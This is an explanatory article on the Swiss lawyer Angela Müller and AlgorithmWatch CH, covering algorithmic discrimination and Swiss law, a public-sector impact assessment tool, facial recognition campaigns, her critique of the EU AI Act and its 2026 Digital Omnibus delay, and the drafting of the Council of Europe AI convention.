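# Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch CH on the EU AI Act, the Council of Europe AI convention and Swiss AI law

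## From human rights law to automated decisions, discrimination and facial recognition

Angela Müller is a Swiss human rights lawyer who directs AlgorithmWatch CH, a Zurich non-profit that studies how algorithms affect people and campaigns for rules on their use. Most of her public work concerns the European Union's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act, the Council of Europe's AI convention and Swiss law. Switzerland belongs to the Council of Europe but not to the EU.

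Müller has a master's degree in political philosophy and ethics and a doctorate in law from the University of Zurich. Her doctoral research examined how far human rights law applies across borders in an age of globalisation and new technologies, according to her AlgorithmWatch staff profile, *Angela Müller*. She joined AlgorithmWatch CH in 2021, led the policy team for four years, and now runs the Zurich organisation and sits on the executive board of its sister organisation in Berlin. In February 2024 she also became a shareholder of the German non-profit company (AlgorithmWatch, 2024).

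Müller also advises some of the institutions that her organisation lobbies. According to AlgorithmWatch CH's *Dr. Angela Müller*, she has given evidence to the Swiss parliament, the German Bundestag and the Council of Europe, belongs to expert groups within the Swiss federal administration and to the Federal Media Commission, and does postdoctoral research at the University of Zurich.

Matthias Spielkamp, Lorenz Matzat and others founded AlgorithmWatch in about 2017. It investigates particular systems, analyses the law around them and turns the results into recommendations for politicians. Müller described this work in *«Es geht nicht darum, Technologie zu verteufeln»* ("It is not about demonising technology", 2024), an interview with Isabel Knobel for "Frauenfragen", the journal of the Federal Commission for Women's Issues. She also said that she does not want to ban algorithmic systems.

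An algorithm is a set of instructions, which Müller compares to a recipe (when the water boils, add the spaghetti). An automated decision-making (ADM) system is software that makes, prepares or recommends decisions about people, whether or not it uses machine learning. Examples include a program that sorts job applications and a points table that ranks unemployed people. Fundamental rights, such as privacy, equality and free expression, are those that constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights guarantee.

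### How software discriminates without a protected trait

A program can still treat women or immigrants worse when sex or origin is removed from the data, because other details, known as proxies, carry much of the same information. AlgorithmWatch CH's position paper on protection from algorithmic discrimination, *Schutz vor algorithmischer Diskriminierung* (2023), gives two examples: a postcode often hints at income or a migrant background, and "30 years' work experience" means an applicant is at least about 45.

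Suppose a firm has records of 1,000 past applicants, 800 men and 200 women. Its managers hired 160 of the men (20 percent) but only 20 of the women (10 percent). A developer deletes the column for sex and trains a program on the records to predict who will be hired. Fifty of the old CVs mention dancing, 40 from women and 10 from men. If dancers were hired at the same rate as other applicants of their sex, the firm hired four of those women and two of those men, or 12 percent of the dancers. It hired about 18 percent of everyone else. The program therefore marks down applicants who mention dancing, most of whom are women.

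The firm follows the ranking and hires fewer women, and those hires become the next round of training data, creating a feedback loop. The position paper describes the same loop in policing. Police send patrols to a district because of a forecast, the patrols find more crime there than elsewhere, and the new figures seem to confirm the forecast.

In a similar case, Amazon tested recruiting software that gave women's CVs lower scores, and attempts to correct it reportedly failed, as Daviet recounts in *Automatically rejected?*, an explainer for AlgorithmWatch CH. Amazon has said it dropped the project before using the software.

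Bias can also be explicit. The Austrian employment service used a score for jobseekers' chances of finding work that deducted points for care duties from women but not from men. Müller cites this case in ellexx's *Beeinflusst KI die finanzielle Lage von Frauen, Angela Müller?*, an interview about women and money. The objection is to an office using a past disadvantage to decide who gets help, even though the deduction may well have described the Austrian labour market accurately.

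Even a sound forecast can cause problems when people use it. Müller told Knobel that most people follow the system's recommendation when it shows red or green, a tendency called automation bias, so software meant only to provide advice ends up determining the decision.

Knobel objected that people discriminate too and that an algorithm might do better. Müller agreed that humans are biased but pointed to scale, since a judge decides one or a few cases a day and a program can decide a great many in a short time. She added that a court documents its ruling, that the convicted person can appeal, and that the accused can argue with a human being beforehand. The argument about scale seems the strongest. The comparison with a court makes human decisions look better than many of them are, because a recruiter skimming hundreds of CVs does not hear the applicants or write down reasons either. It is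 also easier to test a program on thousands of cases than to test a recruiter that way. Müller accepts that algorithms can uncover discrimination because they are good at finding patterns, provided that somebody makes fairness an explicit goal.

### The gap in Swiss law

Article 8 of the Swiss constitution prohibits discrimination on grounds such as origin, sex, age, language and disability, but in principle it binds only the state. The constitution also obliges the state to prevent discrimination between private parties, yet parliament has never passed a general law to do this. Müller and her organisation want to close this gap most of all, because private companies use automated systems to allocate flats, price insurance, check credit and fill jobs.

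Pannatier and Daviet, in *How and why algorithms discriminate*, go as far as to write that there are no legal means of acting against discrimination by private companies' systems. That is too strong, at least for employment. Daviet lists several protections in her own piece on hiring:

- Under the Code of Obligations, employers may process only the data they need to judge an applicant's suitability, and may not discriminate in hiring on any of the grounds in the constitution.
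- The Gender Equality Act entitles an applicant who suspects sex discrimination to an explanation of the decision. It gives no such right to someone who suspects that a surname was the reason.
- The Data Protection Act requires companies to tell people about fully automated decisions. The Federal Council, the seven-member Swiss government, takes the view that this duty does not cover the pre-selection of applicants, since a rejection at that stage has no legal consequences and causes no significant harm.

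That reading removes the duty at the stage where applicant software does most of its sorting. The criminal code also has a provision against discrimination based on race, ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation, as AlgorithmWatch CH notes elsewhere. In practice, applicants rarely know that software assessed them, so they cannot invoke their rights.

In the 2023 position paper, AlgorithmWatch CH asks for a general ban on discrimination by private parties, perhaps in an equal treatment act, and for protection that covers proxies and combinations of traits. It wants regular impact assessments and independent audits for both companies and authorities. It also wants the accused party to carry most of the burden of proof. Finally, it asks that associations have the right to sue, so that a case does not depend on a single victim proving that a program singled her out. Müller also made this last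 demand in her own name in the "Frauenfragen" interview.

Academic lawyers have reached a similar conclusion. *Protection contre la discrimination algorithmique*, a legal opinion by Braun Binder and Thouvenin for two federal commissions, examines racial and sex discrimination by algorithms. "There is no legal vacuum, but protection is fragmented," Nadja Braun Binder said in Swissinfo's *AI-driven discrimination*. The two professors call for a general anti-discrimination law covering the public and private sectors. The interior minister, Elisabeth Baume-Schneider, replied that the opinion compels the government to act, but she left any change of law to the Federal Council and parliament. Braun Binder has a link to AlgorithmWatch, since her team at the University of Basel had earlier worked with it on a study for the Canton of Zurich.

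A white paper by ITSL (2024), a research centre at the University of Zurich, sets out two narrower alternatives to a general act for closing the gap: adding a new principle to the Data Protection Act, or treating discrimination as a violation of personality rights under the Civil Code. Either would probably require less of parliament than a new statute. A later section covers the Federal Council's AI bill, due by the end of 2026.

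AlgorithmWatch CH spent three years in FINDHR, an EU-funded research project on hiring, with universities, the recruitment firm Randstad and others. In September 2025 the partners released guides for developers, personnel departments and policymakers, along with software and training courses. They had also interviewed jobseekers in seven European countries. According to AlgorithmWatch CH's *Discrimination through AI hiring tools*, many interviewees had received automated rejections outside working hours and concluded that no human had read their application. A related report, which WIDE+ presents in *New publication ‘Participatory Action Research in Europe around Algorithmic Tools in Hiring Processes’*, draws on work with 167 people at increased risk of discrimination. This research is good evidence of how jobseekers experience automated hiring, but it cannot show how often the software discriminates.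 The timing of a rejection also doesn't establish that no human read the application, since somebody may have scheduled the email.

### The impact assessment tool

AlgorithmWatch had already proposed a procedure for public authorities. *Automated Decision-Making Systems in the Public Sector* (Loi, Mätzener et al., 2021) presents an impact assessment tool that grew out of the Zurich study. The philosopher Michele Loi was the lead author, and Müller was one of three collaborators. They start from the premise that the state owes people more openness than a company does, because nobody can choose a different tax office or employment office. They define an impact assessment as a documented check before and during a system's use.

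They reject assigning whole categories of software to a risk class in advance, roughly the approach the EU later took in the AI Act. Instead, the authority examines each system in its own setting. Particular answers trigger particular duties to document, and the authority does not calculate a risk score.

The first checklist has 19 questions, which the authority should answer at the start of a project. Eleven concern harm, including whether the system uses sensitive data, whether hackers have a motive to attack it, whether it influences decisions about individuals, and whether a wrong decision is reversible. Four concern fairness and four concern human control. If no answer gives a warning sign and the officials see no other ethical issue, they simply keep their answers on file. A single warning sign requires a transparency report, and a flow chart shows which of the 20 items on the second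 checklist the report must cover.

Suppose a canton buys a program modelled on the Austrian one. The program estimates each jobseeker's chance of finding work from age, sex, education, care duties, health and postcode, and advisers use the estimate to allocate places on training courses. The main results would be as follows.

| Question on the first checklist | Answer | What the report must cover |
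|---|---|---|
| Does the system use specially protected data? | Yes, on health | Privacy goals, people affected, safeguards, remaining risks |
| Does it influence decisions about individuals? | Yes, on training places | Goals for fairness and explainability, test methods, handling of errors |
| Can people opt out, or prove a mistake without going to court? | No | Who answers complaints, how people can challenge a result, monitoring, comparison with the old procedure |
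| Does it rely on a statistical model of people? | Yes | How the office measured bias, which unfairness remains and why |
| Does it depend on a supplier's data or computers? | Yes | Effects on the office's own staff |

In the third row, a woman with a low score gets no course and is still out of work a year later. The forecast looks correct, but it may have come true because she didn't get the course, and she has no way to prove it was wrong.

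The fourth row leads to a problem that documentation cannot remove. Suppose the program sorts 300 men and 300 women into "good chance" and "poor chance", and each label turns out right 80 percent of the time for both sexes. In this canton, 180 of the men and 120 of the women would find work. To reach that accuracy, the program has to put 200 men but only 100 women in the "good chance" group. It then wrongly labels 20 of the 180 employable men (11 percent) and 40 of the 120 employable women (33 percent) "poor chance". The program is fair by one measure but plainly unfair by another, and as long as the two groups' real prospects differ, an imperfect forecast generally cannot satisfy both. Loi and colleagues illustrate the same conflict with a fictional Swiss score for prisoners' risk of reoffending. Under their tool, the authority must state which measure it chose and defend the choice, but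 the tool does not settle which measure is right.

An authority fills in the report in stages. It states the problem and names the people responsible before design begins, describes methods and performance after testing, and records any challenges once the system is running. Loi and colleagues want the report published in a register of all ADM systems in the public sector. If there is a good reason for secrecy, they want it to go to a named oversight body instead.

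The authors acknowledge that the questions do not cover every risk and that the tool does not specify who should answer them. They consider transparency necessary for ethical use but not sufficient. In the fictional prison report, for example, the specimen answer to who answers challenges from the people affected is "No one," which counts as a proper entry because it is honest. An authority could therefore complete the whole procedure and still run a system that leaves people with no remedy, unless publication embarrassed it into changing course or a law forbade it.

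There is little evidence that the tool has been used. It appears in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. In *Using AI responsibly*, AlgorithmWatch CH now offers it free to companies as well and describes a joint project that combined it with panels of affected people and staff, but names no authority or company that has completed a report.

The idea of a register has spread. In 2024 the federal administration had a database of about 70 AI projects, to which offices contributed voluntarily. The Canton of Zurich had drafted a duty to list systems that affect fundamental rights, as part of a revision of its information and data protection law. In *Öffentliche Verzeichnisse sind ideal, um über die Risiken und Chancen von KI zu diskutieren* (2024), another interview with Knobel, the lawyer Liliane Obrecht credited the draft largely to AlgorithmWatch. She is not an independent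 source, since she sits on the board of AlgorithmWatch's Swiss organisation.

A December 2026 study for TA-Swiss, the Swiss foundation for technology assessment, suggests that the need has grown. The researchers examined social scoring by the state, meaning digital systems that rate people's behaviour to support decisions or steer conduct. They found that Swiss authorities already classify and profile people in several fields but that none runs a system covering the whole population, according to Netzwoche's *Studie fordert klare Regeln für staatliches Social Scoring* (2026). For example, the migration office tested an algorithm for placing asylum seekers in the canton where they are most likely to find work. It uses age, sex, origin, language and skills, so it closely resembles the jobseeker score. The researchers recommend a democratic debate before any far-reaching system starts, human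 control over automated decisions and a ban on some forms of state surveillance. Johan Rochel, who co-wrote the study, warned that scoring could become established gradually through tests and pilot projects.

### Facial recognition in public spaces

AlgorithmWatch CH had made the same argument about pilot projects in its campaign against facial recognition, which it launched in November 2021 with Amnesty International's Swiss section and Digitale Gesellschaft, a Swiss digital rights association. Reclaim Your Face's *People across Switzerland reclaim their faces and public spaces!* reported that the three groups had opened a petition. The three groups' *Verbot des Einsatzes von biometrischen Erkennungssystemen im öffentlich zugänglichen Raum* (2023) sets out their full case.

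They want to ban remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces, by matching them against a database. The ban would apply to authorities and private companies in streets, stations, schools, stadiums and shopping centres, and they want it to cover searches of old footage as well as live cameras. They do not object here to a passport gate that compares one traveller with one passport.

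The campaigners' central argument for a ban is the chilling effect. People who know that a camera could identify them may stay away from a demonstration, or from a bar that would reveal their sexual orientation. They cannot tell when the system is running, so the possibility is enough to change what they do, even if the police hardly ever use it. The campaigners also cite discrimination, because facial recognition tends to recognise women and darker-skinned people less well, and a false match can lead to an unjustified check or even an arrest. They reject a moratorium until the software improves, because better technology would not remove the chilling effect and, in their view, a system without errors would only be a more effective instrument of surveillance.

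The police have a serious argument for using facial recognition. A picture of a suspect is of little use until someone can identify the person, and software can search a database far faster than an officer can. Searching for one suspect after a known crime is also very different from scanning everyone who crosses a square. By 2023 the police of Aargau, Neuchâtel, Schaffhausen, St. Gallen and Vaud were using face matching in investigations.

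Amnesty International Schweiz, Digitale Gesellschaft Schweiz and AlgorithmWatch Schweiz accept that security is a legitimate aim, but they argue that legal limits do not last because, once the equipment is in place, a small amendment to an existing law extends its use to new purposes. The disagreement depends on whether this is true. If legal limits hold, a narrow power to search after serious crimes looks defensible, and the total ban goes too far. The campaigners infer the chilling effect rather than measuring it, and their argument is more convincing for live cameras than for a single image from a crime scene.

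Local parliaments were receptive at first. By 2023, motions had succeeded in the cities of Zurich, St. Gallen and Lausanne and in the canton of Basel-Stadt, while Amnesty International's *Verbot Gesichtserkennung* listed others still pending in Lucerne, Geneva, Basel-Landschaft and the canton of Zurich. These votes mostly instructed or asked an executive to act, and a city has little power over a cantonal police force. The campaigners acknowledged these limits and valued the decisions partly as a signal.

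In November 2025, however, the parliament of the canton of Zurich voted 87 to 86 to let the cantonal government run pilot tests of facial recognition. The cantonal justice director, Jacqueline Fehr, had spoken against the proposal, while supporters accused the left of hostility to technology, as Bodoky (2025) reported in *Zurich cantonal council wants facial recognition in public spaces*. The amendment became part of the same revision of the information and data protection law that was to introduce the public register, and a final vote was still to come.

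Swiss data protection law does not expressly ban facial recognition, but it treats biometric data that identify a person as especially sensitive, and an authority may process them only if an act of parliament provides a basis for it. Cantonal police are subject to cantonal law, which has a similar requirement, and leading legal scholars consider the existing police use unlawful because it lacks such a basis. The EU's AI Act goes further and restricts live identification by the police, with exceptions.

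The next ruling may come from the Federal Supreme Court, on a different Zurich statute: the canton's revised police act, which Digitale Gesellschaft and others challenged in August 2026. The act would let the police use AI systems to merge personal data from several sources and derive probabilities about individuals. Digitale Gesellschaft's *«Minority Report» in Zürich* (2026) calls this preventive mass surveillance. Political parties have joined the complaint, according to Inside IT's *Beschwerde gegen KI im Zürcher Polizeigesetz* (2026).

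## The EU AI Act: her criticism and what became law, 2021 to 2026

The European Commission published its draft AI Act, the first proposal anywhere for a binding law on AI across all sectors, on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, argued over it until December 2023. Müller analysed the draft as a lawyer and lobbied for changes on AlgorithmWatch's behalf.

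### How the 2021 draft worked

The Commission wrote the draft as a product safety law. Its legal basis was Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national rules for the single market. Most duties fell on the provider, which develops or markets an AI system, and far fewer on the deployer, which uses it.

The draft took a risk-based approach, sorting AI uses into classes and attaching stricter duties to the higher ones. Müller's *Der Artificial Intelligence Act der EU* (2022), the lead article in the first 2022 issue of the Swiss law journal "EuZ", describes four classes:

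- The draft banned four practices: harmful subliminal manipulation, harmful exploitation of people's age or disability, social scoring by public authorities, and live remote biometric identification by the police in public places. The last ban had wide exceptions.
- High-risk systems included AI in products that already needed outside testing, and AI for certain uses in eight listed areas, such as education, employment, policing and migration.
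- For chatbots, deepfakes and a few other systems, people had to learn that they were dealing with AI.
- All other systems carried no duties.

The draft classed programs for ranking job applicants as high-risk. A firm selling one would have had to manage risks, check its training data, write technical documentation, keep logs and make human supervision possible. It would then have assessed its own compliance. If it followed the official European technical standards, the authorities would have presumed that the program met the law. The firm would have added a CE mark, the EU's label for products that meet its safety rules, and entered the program in an EU database. An employer who bought the program would have had to follow the instructions, supervise it and watch for risks, but the draft gave rejected applicants no rights.

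Among the listed uses, only biometric systems were subject to outside inspection, and their providers could avoid it by following the standards. Fines could reach €30 million or 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

### Müller's article in "EuZ"

Müller welcomed the draft's transparency rules but doubted that anyone could assign a system to a risk class in advance, because the risk depends on who uses it, for what and on whom. She preferred the two-stage check from the impact assessment tool she had worked on with Loi and colleagues. Since she expected the classes to remain, she also asked for a way to update all of them. Under the draft, the Commission could add uses within the eight high-risk areas, but adding an area or a ban would require changing the law.

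She argued that listing a use as high-risk also makes it legitimate, often before any public debate on whether to allow it. Her point is more political than legal, since a high-risk label doesn't override a national ban, and many of the listed uses were already happening without special rules.

Müller's objections to the bans were more specific. The rules on manipulation required physical or psychological harm, whereas fundamental rights law requires only interference with a right. The biometric ban covered only live systems, although Müller considered it no less troubling to identify demonstrators from a recording. Because the ban applied only to the use of such systems, European firms could still sell them to police forces abroad.

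The article also explained why the Act would reach Swiss companies. Under Article 2, the law applies wherever the provider or deployer is based, if the system or its results are used in the EU. A Zurich firm that scores applicants for an employer in Munich therefore has to comply. Müller's own example was a Swiss government chatbot that Swiss citizens living in the EU consult. She expected many firms to build one version for both markets, which would give people in Switzerland some of the protection too. She thought companies might press for equivalent Swiss rules, but she did not conclude that Switzerland should copy the Act.

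### The Bundestag hearing of September 2022

In July 2022 the Czech government, which then chaired the Council's negotiations, proposed a narrower text. On 26 September the digital committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, heard eight experts. Müller's written statement, *Sachverständigenstellungnahme* (2022), gave the positions of AlgorithmWatch and a wider coalition. More than 120 organisations had signed the coalition's 2021 declaration.

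She began with the definition of AI. The Czech text covered only systems that operate with "autonomy" and use machine learning or approaches based on logic or knowledge. Müller feared that this would leave out simple tools such as SyRI, a Dutch system that used a spreadsheet and a script to produce risk profiles of people. A Dutch court had stopped SyRI on human rights grounds. She argued that risk does not depend on technical complexity, and that a narrow definition would give companies a reason to avoid advanced methods. She therefore defended the Commission's original definition, although in "EuZ" she had criticised its list of techniques as unclear.

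The Czech text also limited the high-risk class to systems whose output took effect immediately or was the sole basis for a decision. Müller objected that this would exempt any system with a human somewhere in the process from the high-risk rules. Her example was the Dutch childcare benefits algorithm, part of a scandal that brought down the government. According to the Bundestag's verbatim record, *Wortprotokoll der 17. Sitzung* (2022), she also repeated her objection to fixed risk lists at the hearing.

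She wanted deployers to assess the impact of a high-risk system before and during each use and to publish the results. She also wanted them to register every such use in the EU database, and public authorities to register all their AI systems, whatever the risk. The German government supported that last demand. Anke Domscheit-Berg, a member of parliament, told the hearing that she had asked the government about AI in federal authorities and learned of 86 uses, only one of which had gone through a risk classification.

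Müller wanted people to be told when a high-risk system is assessing them and to receive an explanation of the result, even if an official made the final decision. EU data protection law offers little help there, because its rule on automated decisions does not cover software that only supports a human. Müller also asked for a right to complain to a supervisory authority and a right not to be subject to an unlawful system. At the hearing she added that associations should be able to sue, which she also calls for in Switzerland.

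She discussed biometric identification only in the oral session. The proposed ban applied to the police but not to schools, transport companies or private firms, and it did not cover recorded footage. It would also leave the cameras in place, so their chilling effect would continue.

She also worried about enforcement. The Commission had planned between one and 25 full-time posts per member state, which she called clearly insufficient. She asked for independent authorities with expertise in fundamental rights, and for outside audits or public scrutiny of what companies and authorities say about their own systems. She warned that the standards bodies are opaque, open to industry lobbying and often short of human rights expertise.

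### The case against a broad law

Several experts thought the Commission's draft defined AI far too broadly. Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI, pointed out that the definition covered all statistical methods, so even averaging two numbers would count as AI. Michael Backes, who runs a research centre for information security, supported regulation in principle but agreed that the definition covered a large part of software. Daniel Abbou of the KI Bundesverband, the German AI industry association, made the same complaint in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (2022) and proposed using the OECD's definition instead. He added that small firms could not afford the assessments.

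The calculator example is a good argument against the drafting but a weaker one against the law, because meeting the definition triggered few duties by itself. A calculator used outside the listed areas would have carried none. Joachim Bühler of the TÜV association, whose members test products for a living, cited estimates that 5 to 15 percent of AI would be high-risk. Glauner expected the share to approach 100 percent and gave the example of a Google search, since its result might distress someone, but web search was not among the listed uses.

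Jonas Andrulis, the founder of the AI company Aleph Alpha, opposed special rules for AI. He agreed with Müller that if a company discriminates, it makes no difference whether it used deep learning or punched cards. He concluded that the law should ban a few uses, permit the rest and hold companies responsible for the damage. That would spare small firms a lot of paperwork, but victims would have to discover and prove what happened. Müller's demands for notice and registration address that difficulty.

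Glauner also wanted to tighten the existing rules for cars, medicine and other sectors instead of passing one law for everything. In cancer screening, he said, the doctor decides, not the software. Müller's reply to the Czech text also applies here, since people tend to follow a recommendation. The SPD-Fraktion's *KI-Regulierung als Chance für Vertrauen und Wettbewerb* (2022) reported on the day of the hearing that the German government, like Müller, criticised the proposed weakening of the high-risk class.

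### What the negotiators accepted

Parliament and the governments reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after a final 36-hour round of talks. In a press release shortly before, AlgorithmWatch quoted Müller urging members of parliament not to go behind people's backs by accepting widespread use of AI in the most sensitive areas.

AlgorithmWatch's press release on the result, *AI Act deal*, credited civil society with winning a mandatory impact assessment, public registration of some uses, and rights to an explanation and to complain. The list of bans had also grown to include some predictive policing, the sorting of people by sensitive traits such as sexual orientation, and emotion recognition at work and in education. Müller commented that the Act alone would "not do the trick".

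The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The table compares Müller's demands with the text that the legislators adopted that year.

| Demand | Text of 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A definition that includes simple software | Article 3 covers systems that infer how to produce results; a recital excludes software that only executes rules written by people | Mostly refused |
| Case-by-case assessment, or at least a way to update every list | Fixed lists remain; the Commission can add high-risk uses but not bans | Mostly refused |
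| No human-in-the-loop exception from the high-risk class | Article 6(3) exempts some preparatory and minor tasks | Partly met |
| Impact assessment by all deployers of high-risk systems | Article 27 binds public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of credit scoring or of risk pricing in life and health insurance | Partly met |
| Registration of all high-risk uses and all AI in the public sector | Article 49 covers high-risk uses by public authorities | Partly met |
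| Notice to people affected | Article 26 requires it for listed high-risk systems that make or support decisions | Largely met |
| Explanation and complaint | Articles 86 and 85 | Largely met |
| Right not to be subject to an unlawful system | None | Refused |
| Outside audits in sensitive areas | Article 43 leaves most listed uses to the provider's own check | Mostly refused |
| Ban on biometric identification in public spaces | Article 5 bans live police use, with exceptions | Partly met |
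| No national security exemption | Article 2(3) contains one | Refused |
| Well-resourced authorities | Article 70 requires adequate resources but sets no minimum | Partly met |

The new duties for deployers are the clearest success, since the 2021 draft required no impact assessment or register of uses. But an ordinary private employer who uses hiring software is exempt from both, and private hiring is one of the fields where Müller worries most about discrimination. The employer must still tell applicants about the system and, if an applicant asks, explain its role in the decision.

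AlgorithmWatch's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a joint analysis with other organisations, strongly criticised the impact assessment. Two of Müller's colleagues contributed to the analysis, but she is not a named contributor. Deployers must list the risks and say what they will do if harm occurs, but the Act does not expressly oblige them to judge whether the risks are acceptable or to prevent them. They don't have to consult the people affected either. The analysis also objected that public interest organisations cannot lodge complaints. That seems too pessimistic, because Article 85 allows any "natural or legal person" to complain, which should include an association. However, the Act gives associations no general right to represent a victim.

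Abbou's side largely won on the Act's definition of AI, which closely follows the OECD's. The Act would probably not cover a tool like SyRI if officials had written all of the tool's rules.

### The exceptions

Article 6(3) gives developers a say in whether their own systems are high-risk, which Müller criticises. A provider may decide that a listed system poses no significant risk because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, checks for deviations from earlier decisions or only prepares an assessment. The provider must document this decision and register the system. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the exception cannot cover the scoring of jobseekers or benefit claimants. It is therefore much narrower than the Czech proposal. A program that flags incomplete benefit applications might still qualify, even if it wrongly flags foreign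 documents more often than domestic ones.

Several articles make exceptions for the police and migration authorities. Article 49(4) puts their high-risk systems in a part of the database that the public cannot see. Under Article 5, the police may use live facial recognition to search for certain victims and missing persons, to avert an attack or to find suspects in serious crimes, if national law permits it and a court or independent authority approves. Article 26(10) allows searches of recorded footage under certain conditions. The coalition objected that suspicion of any crime could be enough for such a search.

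Article 5(1)(f) forbids employers to use emotion recognition on staff and schools to use it on pupils, except for medical or safety reasons, but it does not mention asylum interviews. Software that watches an asylum seeker's face during an interview and estimates whether the person is afraid or lying counts as high-risk. Its provider has to meet the technical requirements, and the authority has to assess the effect on rights. But the system is registered in the closed part of the database, so journalists may never learn that it exists.

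The national security exemption in Article 2(3) goes further, because it takes a system out of the Act entirely. In her 2022 statement, Müller accepted that national security is a matter for the member states, but cited an EU Court of Justice ruling that EU law can still apply in that field. She argued that a government could decide its own security policy while the companies that build the tools met the same standards as everyone else. The exemption covers only systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a camera network that the police also use against ordinary crime stays under the Act. The Act creates no procedure for checking whether a government has labelled a system honestly.

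Carme Artigas, the Spanish minister who led the talks for the governments, said there were "no loopholes" that undermined fundamental rights, according to Access Now, a digital rights group that disputed her claim. The word "loopholes" is a little misleading, since governments negotiated these exceptions openly and on purpose. In AlgorithmWatch's *AI Act about to finally become law?* (2024), Müller blamed the disproportionate influence of national governments and law enforcement lobbies. The complaint about lobbies is fair enough, but elected governments are half of the EU's legislature, and most of them wanted their police to have these powers.

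### Can a product safety law protect rights?

Müller later restated her objection to the Act's whole design in an interview with Democracy Technologies, saying that AI would get the same CE mark as hair dryers and child car seats. A manufacturer can test whether a hair dryer overheats before selling it, but an AI provider cannot test in advance whether an office will use a score to deny people help, because that depends on the office. She doubted that technical measures by providers could prevent violations of rights, although she considered the new impact assessments and the register of uses important gains.

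The Commission's defenders can reply that it had few alternatives. The EU may legislate only where its treaties give it power, and they contain no general power to pass laws on fundamental rights. Article 16 of the treaty covers personal data, and the Act relies on it for some of the biometric and policing rules. Article 19 covers discrimination, but every member state must agree to laws based on it. Under Article 114, the Commission could propose one law for all sectors, and a majority of governments could pass it.

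This explains the Act's form better than its gaps. The Act is based mainly on Article 114, yet the legislators added a right to an explanation and a right to complain, so the treaty did not prevent them from giving individuals rights. They could presumably also have required an impact assessment from every employer. Müller's argument on national security also depended on the single market basis, which let her claim that the EU could regulate the companies even where it could not regulate the security services.

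### The Digital Omnibus

The main duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. They were due on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, moved them to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in regulated products is now 2 August 2028. An authority that today buys a system to score benefit claimants therefore has no duty under the Act to carry out the impact assessment that AlgorithmWatch campaigned for.

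The Commission proposed the change in November 2025. Member states were late in naming their supervisory authorities, and the technical standards were not ready, according to Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing for the European Parliament. The Commission also wanted to cut companies' administrative costs. One proposal would have spared providers from registering systems that they had exempted from the high-risk class under Article 6(3), according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. Sixty organisations, public bodies and individuals opposed it in *AI Omnibus* (2026), a statement from EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups. Without registration, outsiders would find it much harder to notice when a provider had understated its own system's risk.

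AlgorithmWatch opposed the final deal as an organisation. It joined the call to reject the amendment in Amnesty International's joint statement *EU*, which argued that the text of 7 May 2026 weakened the Act and encouraged industry lobbying. In *The AI Omnibus*, AlgorithmWatch said that the deal delayed safeguards, reduced transparency and created new loopholes. The amendment also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. AlgorithmWatch called those harms real and severe but objected to adding the bans to a supposedly technical amendment, while emotion recognition on migrants and the export of surveillance technology remained legal.

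The Commission had a practical case for some delay, because a company cannot easily prove that it meets an unfinished standard. EDRi (2026), in a joint analysis with AlgorithmWatch and others, replied that the Commission should have provided guidance, money and enforcement staff instead of reopening the law. The delay also supports one of Müller's oldest objections, her 2022 warning against relying on technical standards to protect rights. Waiting for those standards has helped to postpone duties that hardly need them, such as telling a job applicant that software assessed the application.

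## The Council of Europe convention: the dispute over companies and national security, 2022 to 2026

While the EU was negotiating the AI Act, the Council of Europe was drafting an international treaty on AI. The organisation, founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg, is separate from the EU. Its 46 member states include Switzerland and all 27 EU countries. It works to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights. It drafts treaties, which each state can choose to join, but unlike the EU it cannot pass laws that apply directly in its member states.

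Müller saw a "very promising opportunity" in the planned AI convention because it would start from human rights instead of product safety. But in her interview with Democracy Technologies, she also explained that a state that joins has to put the convention into national law, and that nobody can sue a state in the Strasbourg court for breaking it. Someone who claims that an AI tool violated a right under the European Convention on Human Rights can still bring a case there, and the judges can then use the AI convention to interpret that right.

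The Council of Europe chose a framework convention, which sets out broad principles and leaves states considerable freedom in applying them. An ordinary convention would have imposed more concrete duties and given rights to individuals. According to Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a 2020 preparatory study listed three points in favour of the looser form: detailed rules might be premature, more states would join, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation.

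### Drafting behind closed doors

The Committee on Artificial Intelligence first met in Rome in April 2022. Its members were the Council of Europe's 46 member states. The EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, also took part. Switzerland chaired the negotiations. AlgorithmWatch was a non-voting observer, as it had been on the preparatory committee in 2020 and 2021, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. In all, 68 representatives of civil society and industry were observers.

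The first drafts applied to public and private actors. They also gave people specific rights, such as access to records, review by a human and notice that they were dealing with an AI system.

In January 2023, the committee moved the drafting into a group open only to the EU and states that might sign the convention. The US government had proposed excluding civil society, according to Euractiv reporting summarised in Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process*. AlgorithmWatch, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) and two other organisations protested, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). Observers could still attend the plenary sessions and comment on drafts. Later that month, AlgorithmWatch and six partners reminded the negotiators of their human rights mandate in a joint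 statement, which AlgorithmWatch CH introduced in *Civil society observers call for an effective Council of Europe Convention*.

The plenary sessions were a poor substitute. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic member of parliament who followed the talks for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, could not enter the drafting group either. Ævarsdóttir (2024) reported in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the group settled the convention's scope so late that the plenary had no time for a meaningful debate. Stoyanova points out that such secrecy is normal for the organisation's treaties. The exclusion was therefore less exceptional than the protests suggested, but the secrecy still prevents outsiders from checking which government asked for which change.

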